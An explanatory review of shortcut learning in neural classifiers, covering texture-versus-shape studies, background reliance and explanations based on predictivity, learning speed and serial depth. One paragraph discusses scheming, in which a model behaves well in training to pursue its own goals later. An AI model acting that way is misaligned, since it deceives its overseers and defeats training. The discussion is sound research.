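# Shortcut features in vision and language classifiers: do networks prefer what is cheap to compute?

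## What a shortcut is, and three explanations of why a network takes one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of classifiers to rely on properties of their input that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" or "camel" and film reviews into "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is a survey of cases from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring, and much later work builds on it.

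A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero). The first layer receives pixel values or codes for words, and the last produces a score for each category. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network labelled examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong the scores are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats it thousands of times or more. It doesn't specify which properties of the input to use, so the network can learn to use any that lower the loss.

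If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will do almost as well as a rule that detects cows. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports a commercial labelling service's output for a few photographs. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an Alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports a proper test with wildlife cameras. A network that misclassified 19% of animal images from the camera sites in its training data misclassified 41% from new sites in the same region. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites, so the background may not explain the whole rise.

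Grass is a shortcut feature here, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. The animal's appearance is the core feature, the property that the task is meant to test, and it predicts the label in both cases. People have to decide which feature is which, because the training data alone doesn't determine it.

Geirhos and colleagues make this precise with nested sets of decision rules. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Only some of those also work on fresh examples from the same source, which is how researchers usually test a classifier. Only some of the rules that pass this test keep working when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the usual test but fails when conditions change, so researchers cannot detect it from an ordinary test score.

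In their toy example, the training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small three-layer network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. More generally, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper found that such predictors behaved very differently in use, in fields including medical imaging and language processing.

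When several functions fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on the inductive bias of the learning method, its tendency to pick some functions over others. The architecture, the loss function and the details of gradient descent all contribute to this bias. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have kept it from taking the position shortcut. The survey concludes that networks always learn "the easiest possible solution", but this explains almost nothing unless we can say what is easy without first looking at what the network learned. The survey lists this difficulty as an open problem.

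### Three explanations

A network "prefers" a feature only in the sense that training tends to produce weights that use it. There are three main explanations for why the preferred feature is so often a shortcut, and more than one may be true of the same network.

The predictivity explanation assumes the least. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data; a feature with a predictivity of 0.9 indicates the right label nine times in ten. This explanation attributes the shortcut to the training photographs: the network uses grass because grass predicts "cow" in them, and no further preference is needed.

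According to the ease-of-learning explanation, a network prefers the shortcut because it takes fewer examples or training steps to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) proposes this for a network that favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. Networks trained only on the symbols, the more abstract cue, needed by far the most passes through the data, while every other cue took fewer than 100. The paper suggests that training arrives at whichever of two equally good solutions it can reach sooner. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features predicted the label perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The features ranked the same way in how easily a simple readout could recover them from an untrained network, so some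 may be learned sooner because random weights already partly extract them.

One explanation is that the network prefers the shortcut because it takes fewer successive steps to compute. A network can detect a patch of green from a few neighbouring pixels, but to recognise the outline of a cow it must detect edges, then combinations of edges, then how those combinations are arranged across the whole image. The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another to reach a result, so computations that can run in parallel don't add to it.

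*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses "availability" to mean whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity warrants. Availability might be how easily the feature is learned or how little computation it takes.

### Where the predictions differ

| Situation | Computing-cost explanation | Ease-of-learning explanation | Predictivity explanation |
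|---|---|---|---|
| Two features are equally predictive | The network uses the one that needs fewer layers | The network uses the one it learns sooner | No steady preference: both, or either by chance |
| The cheaper feature is less predictive | The network may still use it, if it saves enough steps | The network uses it early in training or with little data, if it is also easier to learn | The network relies more on the better predictor |
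| Both features need the same number of layers | No preference beyond predictivity | The network still prefers the one it learns sooner | No preference beyond predictivity |
| Training data are added | A shift to the better predictor, later if that feature needs many more layers | A shift to the better predictor, later if that feature is much slower to learn | Little change |
| Layers are added to the network | No more shortcut use, and perhaps less | Depends on which feature the extra depth makes easier to learn | No change, once the network can compute both |

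Making cues equally predictive is a good way to test the predictivity explanation, but it tests little else. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training images of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation each fully predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images where these cues disagreed. Three quite different architectures all relied on colour across ten random initialisations, and two of them ignored the other cues altogether. Predictivity cannot explain this preference, because all the cues were equally predictive.

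The other two explanations are much harder to separate, since a feature that needs few layers is usually also quick to learn. In an experiment that shows the problem, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires an "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two things is true) and so needs at least one more layer. In some cases the networks suppressed the hard feature, which had a predictivity of 0.9, in favour of the less reliable easy one. This counts against predictivity as the full explanation, but a supporter of either remaining explanation could have predicted it.

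Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data in which two features needed the same number of layers to compute. They multiplied the signal of one feature by a constant, so a single weighted sum could still recover either. A preference for fewer steps therefore could not explain why a network favored one feature over the other. Yet when the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was the worse predictor. Adding layers strengthened this bias, although one would expect the opposite if networks took shortcuts because they had too few steps. The result shows that something other than serial depth is enough to produce a shortcut, but leaves open whether serial depth contributes in other cases.

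### Short to describe, quick to learn, quick to run

Papers on shortcuts often report that networks prefer "simple" features. The word has at least three meanings, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

A network may prefer a feature because it is short to describe. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a function, which ignores running time. Scimeca and colleagues use this to explain why their networks preferred colour. They approximated description length by the size of the smallest network that could memorise the labels from one cue: about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This ranking closely matches the networks' order of preference. But they varied the network's width and kept its depth at 20 layers, so the figures measure how large a network each cue needs,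 not how many successive steps.

A feature can also be quick to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, join this to description length in one formula. They treat training as a search for the rule p with the lowest total cost

J(p) = L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs compared with the best possible prediction. A shortcut typically has a small L and a larger D. The core rule overtakes it when

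N = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. In a variant where the watermark was the best predictor, more data eventually made them switch from shape to the watermark, so a larger dataset can create reliance on a shortcut as well as remove it.

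They measured L by training networks on growing amounts of data and adding up the excess loss on new examples until learning levelled off, so a "simple" rule is by construction one that the network learns from few examples. The correlation supports a trade-off between ease of learning and predictivity, but the formula does not include running time.

The explanation based on computation needs "cheap" to mean quick to run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this through circuits, which are networks of elementary operations on at most two numbers each. The serial depth of a function is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it, so any particular circuit of reasonable size gives an upper bound. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of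 four units and one output has a serial depth of at most nine, counting operations that run side by side as one step. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply its nonlinear function. The second takes four, because each unit multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs (two steps) and applies its nonlinear function. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add.

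These meanings can differ widely, as a giant lookup table shows. For inputs of 30 binary digits, a table that lists the right answer to every possible input has about a billion rows. Finding the right row takes about 30 successive steps, so the table is fast. But it is very long to describe, and if the answers follow no pattern, it is slow to learn because each row needs its own example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuit specifically to exclude such tables. A classifier that memorises many random watermarks is a smaller version of such a table. Conversely, "apply this one-line scrambling rule a million times" is short to describe but may take a million steps to run.

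### The same computation for every input

A standard feedforward network, which passes information once through its layers in order, also does not save any computation by taking a shortcut. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) treats the number of layer-to-layer transformations as the obvious measure of computing time, and in a feedforward network the experimenter fixes that number in advance. Xue, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2023) note in *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* that most standard networks use a fixed amount of computation however hard the input is. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) survey the exceptions in *Dynamic Neural Networks*. Ordinary language models are not exceptions within a single pass through their layers. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), such a pass cannot give a harder input more successive steps, but a written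 chain of reasoning can.

A network with twenty layers runs all twenty even if the answer was available after the third, and the ordinary loss does not penalize computation time. "Cheap" can therefore only mean that a feature is available after fewer layers or that it uses fewer units and weights. The second sense is closer to description length than to speed. If training does favour features that are available early, it must do so indirectly, for instance because the remaining layers are then free for other useful work.

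The location of shortcuts inside trained networks only partly supports the idea that networks prefer features that take little computation. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread over the whole network, with shallow layers contributing mostly by encoding the shortcut feature and deep layers mostly by losing the core one. Early encoding is what we would expect if networks prefer features that are easy to compute. The loss of the core feature is harder to explain this way, because the deep layers run whether or not they keep it.

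Why networks take shortcuts matters for an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to goals that the model pursues later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses the argument that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning, so scheming would be less likely if training favors fast computations (a speed prior). Examples like the cow on the beach are evidence for a speed prior only if networks take shortcuts because they need fewer steps, rather than because they are quick to learn or predict the label well.

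## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image recognition is that neural networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture where people rely on shape. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on surface patterns such as fur than on an object's outline. The usual view had been that a CNN recognises a car by combining edges into wheels and windows, and those into a whole car. If the paper is right, texture is a shortcut feature for recognising objects and shape is the core feature.

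### The cue-conflict test

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline both indicate "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two indicate different categories, such as a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 texture images, three for each category. The texture image for an animal is typically a patch of skin or fur, while the one for a bottle shows many bottles side by side. The four networks in the main test classified all of these source images correctly, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

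The experimenters combined an object photograph with a texture image using style transfer, which adjusts a new image until a trained network's activations meet two targets. The activations at each position should resemble those for the photograph, which preserves its layout. The correlations between activations, averaged over the whole image, should resemble those for the texture image, which copies its patterns without their arrangement. The experimenters made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out of the score the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

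The study as a whole comprised 48,560 trials with 97 people, spread over nine experiments, but only ten people took the main cue-conflict test. Each of them saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that was meant to cut short any further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

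shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still often chose the shape even after the experimenters told them to ignore it and click on the texture.

Some simpler tests also suggested a bias towards texture but are harder to interpret. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on images reduced to their edges, but their training data contained no such images, and they might fail on them for many reasons. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, the networks showed a weaker bias towards texture, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers combine the conflicting shapes and textures.

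### Removing texture from the training data

Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data. They restyled every ImageNet photograph after a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434 and kept the original label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the painting's texture replaces the object's, so local texture no longer indicates the category, but most large outlines remain. Training on this dataset raised ResNet-50's shape score from 22% to 81%. The training and test images were made with different style-transfer methods, so the rise does not depend on the quirks of a single method. The network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so it lost a texture preference it had already acquired.

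The network's features carried over better when it was trained on restyled images than when it was trained on ordinary ImageNet. The version trained on ordinary ImageNet reached a top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right category is among the network's five highest scores) of 92.9% on ordinary images but only 16.4% on restyled ones. The version trained on restyled images reached 79.0% on restyled images and 82.6% on ordinary ones, as we would expect if it had learned the core feature.

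This experiment shows that the architecture does not force a network to use texture, but it does much less to separate the three explanations. Once texture no longer predicts the label, using it does not improve a network's accuracy, however little compute it takes and however easy it is to learn, so all three explanations predict the switch to shape.

### Small patches, many layers

How far can a network get without shape? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use the overall arrangement of an image. A BagNet, as they call it, computes evidence for every category from each small patch separately and then averages the evidence over all patches. Moving the patches around would not change the result. Geirhos and colleagues took three BagNets that Brendel and Bethge had trained on ImageNet,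 and trained copies of them further on Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives each network's top-5 accuracy on new images from the dataset it last learned from:

| Network | What each local decision can draw on | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole image (224 × 224 pixels) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
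| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A 9-by-9 patch covers less than 0.2% of the image, so 70.0% accuracy is remarkable for a choice among 1,000 categories. The drop to 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet confirms that the restyling removes most of the useful local detail. Brendel and Bethge also found that the patches giving the most evidence for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the photographs show someone holding up a catch.

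BagNets are about as deep as a ResNet-50, so their use of local features doesn't show that such features take little computation. Brendel and Bethge kept the ResNet-50 design almost unchanged but replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter takes no input from neighbouring positions, but it combines all the features that the previous layer computed at its own position, so it counts as a full step of computation. A BagNet-9 puts a tiny patch through dozens of these layers. BagNets also run more slowly than ResNet-50, at about 155 images a second against 570, because they shrink the image less as it passes through the layers.

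Locality and depth do have a real connection, though it runs in only one direction. In a stack of 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit in layer n can see a square of

2n + 1

pixels on each side. It takes four layers to cover 9 pixels and 16 to cover 33 (fewer if the network shrinks the image in between). A feature that spans the whole object therefore needs a minimum number of layers in such a network. A local feature can need few layers or many, depending on how complicated the pattern is. Brendel and Bethge did not train shallower BagNets, so their results don't tell us how many layers the useful local features of ImageNet really need.

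They found that some ordinary networks behave partly like BagNets. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of normal images correctly, and 79.4% after a texture-synthesis program had scrambled their layout. The effect on VGG-16 of masking two distant parts of an image was also close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, which is consistent with the idea that extra layers make a network less reliant on local cues. The cue-conflict scores, however, do not follow depth. AlexNet has only eight layers and had the highest shape score of the four, and Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture preference in a ResNet with 152 layers. These networks differ in much besides depth, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

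### Cropping, blurring and other changes to training

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced most of the texture bias to data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images so that the network sees more variety. The standard recipe for ImageNet cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image and enlarges it. A small crop from the side of a cow still shows the hide but not the outline. Random cropping therefore unintentionally makes shape a less reliable guide to the label.

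When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, the shape score of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the three other networks they tried moved in the same direction. They then returned to random crops and added alterations that damage colour and fine detail. The effects accumulated:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | ImageNet accuracy (first answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
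| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The shape score is a ratio, so it can rise merely because a network gets worse at texture. Here the share of conflict images that the network classified by shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. The network lost 5.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs (last column), as we would expect if texture carries real information about their labels.

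The training objective mattered less. A network can learn from unlabelled photographs by predicting how far each one has been rotated, a task in which a texture that looks the same from every angle is useless. AlexNet trained this way scored 47.0% for shape, against 29.8% with ordinary labels. For ResNet-50 the figures were 32.3% and 21.9%. Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to match differently altered versions of the same photograph, and brought ResNet-50 to 37.0%. But ordinary training with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the increase. Replacing convolution with local attention, which computes how strongly to weigh each nearby position, made almost no difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

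Hermann and colleagues also tested ease of learning directly. They trained networks from scratch to classify conflict images by either shape or texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training data. Their cleanest dataset consisted of Navon figures, which are large letters made up of many small copies of another letter. The large letter represents shape and the small one texture, and the two tasks are equally solvable in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter. Navon figures are very different from photographs of animals, but the result shows that shape is not inherently hard for convolutional networks to learn.

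Their final experiment used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test what information is present there. The probes identified the shape or the texture of conflict images, with chance accuracy at 6.25%. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Probes on the last convolutional block of ResNet-50 identified shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%. Although these networks classified mostly by texture, they still held a good deal of information about shape shortly before the output, and the final layers then lost part of it.

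Like the loss of core features described in the previous section, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks prefer features that take little computation. However, the probe may have computed part of the shape itself. It received the activations from all positions, so it could combine local edges into an outline. In ResNet-50, the accuracy for shape dropped after the network averaged its activations over all positions, which removes most of the information about location.

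### Suppressing one cue at a time

For several years researchers treated the cue-conflict test as the standard measure of texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, then challenged both the test and the conclusion. They found three faults in its design:

- The "texture" in a conflict image also carries colour and bits of shape. A texture image made of many chairs contains the contours of chairs.
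- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is much more texture than shape for a network to pick up.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly tests the second fault. Masking out the background texture raised the networks' shape scores, although the shapes did not change. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on stylised images.

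*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the test. Its scoring considers only 16 categories, whereas the networks normally choose among 1,000. When all 1,000 were allowed, the top answer from the convolutional networks in the study matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. People often could not identify the textures, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Kim and colleagues built a new test with cleaner and better balanced cues, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference. However, they picked categories with an especially distinctive shape or texture, so the even balance may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

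Burgert and colleagues also object to the question itself. When two cues conflict, the more conspicuous one may win, even if the network depends more on the other in ordinary photographs. They therefore measured dependence by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy survived. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. To suppress texture they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and to suppress colour they turned the image grey. Twenty people took the same test as the networks, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and the figures show how much of the original accuracy remained:

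| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

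The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. A longer training schedule with stronger augmentation brought the same architecture from 28% to 62%, close to the vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution. (A version trained on pairs of images and captions came closest to people, with 76%.)

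In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3-by-3 grid leaves squares of about 75 pixels intact, and a 6-by-6 grid leaves squares of about 37. The standard network performed fairly well with the larger squares and badly with the smaller ones. Much of what it used was therefore wider than 37 pixels, which is wider than the patches a BagNet-33 processes but well short of a whole object.

Shuffling also creates sharp edges where the pieces meet. To estimate how much these edges matter, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. With a 4-by-4 grid, the seams reduced it to 81% and the full shuffle to 55%. Shuffling clearly does harm beyond the seams, but the table probably overstates how much the standard network depends on local shape. Part of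 the advantage of modern training may also come from augmentations that cut or mask blocks of the training images, which would make a network less sensitive to such edges.

A reply appeared in 2026. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that a larger loss of accuracy can mean two things: that the network depends more on the cue, or that the manipulation destroyed more of the information that tells the categories apart. To put different manipulations on one scale, they described all images with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed

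SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean),

where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. An SDI (semantic degradation index) of 0 means that the categories are as separable as before. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from a smooth distortion of the image, which disrupts shape. That is the opposite of the 2025 result.

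The matching may not have caused the reversal, though. Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations, replacing shuffling with smooth distortion and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. Before any matching, at the one fixed strength they report for each manipulation, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion (ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after distortion). Blur also weakens edges, so it removes some shape along with the texture. The index, in turn, depends on hand-designed features, which may miss information that a trained network uses. It therefore remains unclear whether a standard network depends more on texture or on local shape in ordinary photographs, and the answer seems to vary with how researchers remove each cue.

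A narrower version of the original claim still holds. Networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way draw much of their evidence from regions smaller than the object, and scrambling the parts hurts their performance far more than it hurts people's. Whether this evidence is called "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition, since Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture. The exact shape scores are unreliable. The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture has the least support, because changes in training alone shift the preference so much.

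### Which explanation fits

Predictivity can explain most of the reliance on texture. BagNet-33 reached 86.4% on ImageNet, so patches too small to contain most outlines still identify the category well. For shape alone there is only a rough figure, the 79.0% that ResNet-50 reached on Stylized-ImageNet, because restyling damages outlines too. If local detail predicts the labels about as well as shape does, a network could come to rely on it heavily without any further preference for it.

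Results from other kinds of images agree. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. Compared with networks trained on everyday pictures, the medical networks depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks more on texture. The useful cue also varies widely with the task in the results of Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, although they describe texture bias as inherent to convolution. They compared an ordinary network with one whose filters cover a wider area, retraining only the last layer of each. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, so training on its labels favours networks that use the coat to tell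 them apart.

Evidence for the ease-of-learning explanation is mixed. Hermann and colleagues followed one ImageNet network through training and found that the share of conflict images it classified by texture peaked very early and then declined, as expected if texture is quicker to learn. But networks may also learn a cue early because it is highly predictive. Texture had no advantage when both cues were equally predictive. The Navon networks learned the large letter at least as easily as the small one, and the networks in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, described earlier, favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label perfectly.

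A preference for local cues may also contribute to texture bias. Even when trained on central crops, ResNet-50 had a shape score of only 28.4%, and its final layers lost information about shape that earlier layers contained. The averaging step near the end of the network may be one reason, because it makes local features easy to count but their arrangement hard to use. This would bias the network towards certain kinds of function, but not because they take fewer successive steps to compute.

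To test whether the number of layers matters independently of locality, researchers could train networks on images in which two cues predict the label equally well: the overall brightness of the image, which a single weighted sum recovers, and a small pattern that takes several layers to recognise. None of the studies above includes such a comparison. If the networks relied on brightness, the result would be hard to interpret, because brightness is probably also quicker to learn. Reliance on the small pattern would be strong evidence that networks favour local cues for some reason other than the amount of computation required.

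## Image backgrounds and the advantage of large features

The background of a photograph can be a shortcut feature, as in the example of cows on grass. Unlike texture, it is separate from the object, and it often fills more of the image than the object does. Experiments with swapped backgrounds show how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. Other experiments vary a feature's size and measure how much more a network relies on it than its predictivity warrants.

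### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. To make their test images, they cut out each object with a segmentation program and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. That photograph came from the object's own class in one version of the test and from a randomly chosen class in the other. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much a matching background helps.

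The table gives the results for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on photographs from the nine classes:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
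| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 11.1%. Across all the architectures in the study, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for networks trained on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for networks trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also found that a network trained on the original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly, and failed on those images when the object stood on a random background.

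Their most quoted figure is that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, since the experimenters could search through many backgrounds for one that worked. The gap for random backgrounds is a better guide to ordinary use.

A background gap does not by itself show that a network prefers backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified roughly 40% to 50% of images correctly, so the background carries information about the label. Even a classifier that used the training data optimally would therefore lose some accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized.

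Another result mildly favours the predictivity explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on datasets that varied sixteenfold in size, and the gap hardly changed. If networks used backgrounds mainly because they can learn them from fewer examples, more data should have shifted them towards the object. However, even the largest dataset may have been too small. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why. Finer categories, one possible explanation, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

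Newer classifiers still depend on backgrounds. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of only 2.4 points for its own design, but DINOv2, a vision transformer with much more elaborate pre-training, did worse than standard convolutional networks. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) split 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different architecture family, into two halves. The study used one half to choose a difficult pairing of objects with backgrounds, and reports that the pairing is also difficult for other classifiers. The architectures probably share this weakness because they learned from the same photographs.

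### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled how well the background predicts the type of bird. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task in this dataset, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds such as gulls from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

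A pre-trained ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. It must have fitted many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new birds, for instance by memorising individual pictures.

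The network's performance early in training is more informative. After a single pass through the data, its average accuracy was already 93.8%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. The bird is the better predictor in principle, so predictivity alone doesn't explain why the network relied on the background first. Ease of learning could explain it, and so could the amount of computation needed, because telling sea from forest may well take fewer layers than telling a gull from a landbird. The mix of classes also contributes, since waterbirds make up only about a quarter of the training images and "landbird" is therefore a good guess for any bird on land.

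Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss in whichever group currently had the highest. With one pass through the data, this raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.0%, so the architecture can learn to use the bird. The exact figures deserve some caution because Waterbirds contains labelling errors. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled "waterbird" are really landbirds, so the test counts an error when a network correctly calls one of them a landbird.

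### Comparing a network with the best possible classifier

Neither dataset comes with a measure of how much the training data justify relying on the background. Hermann and colleagues provide such a measure in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, the study of amplified features described earlier. They generated data for which they could calculate the best possible classifier, then measured how far trained networks differed from it.

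Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. For each feature, the numbers follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is the best guess at the class. A larger μ means less overlap between the classes and a better guess:

predictivity = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.90, and the shortcut's varied from just above 0.5 up to 0.90. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6.

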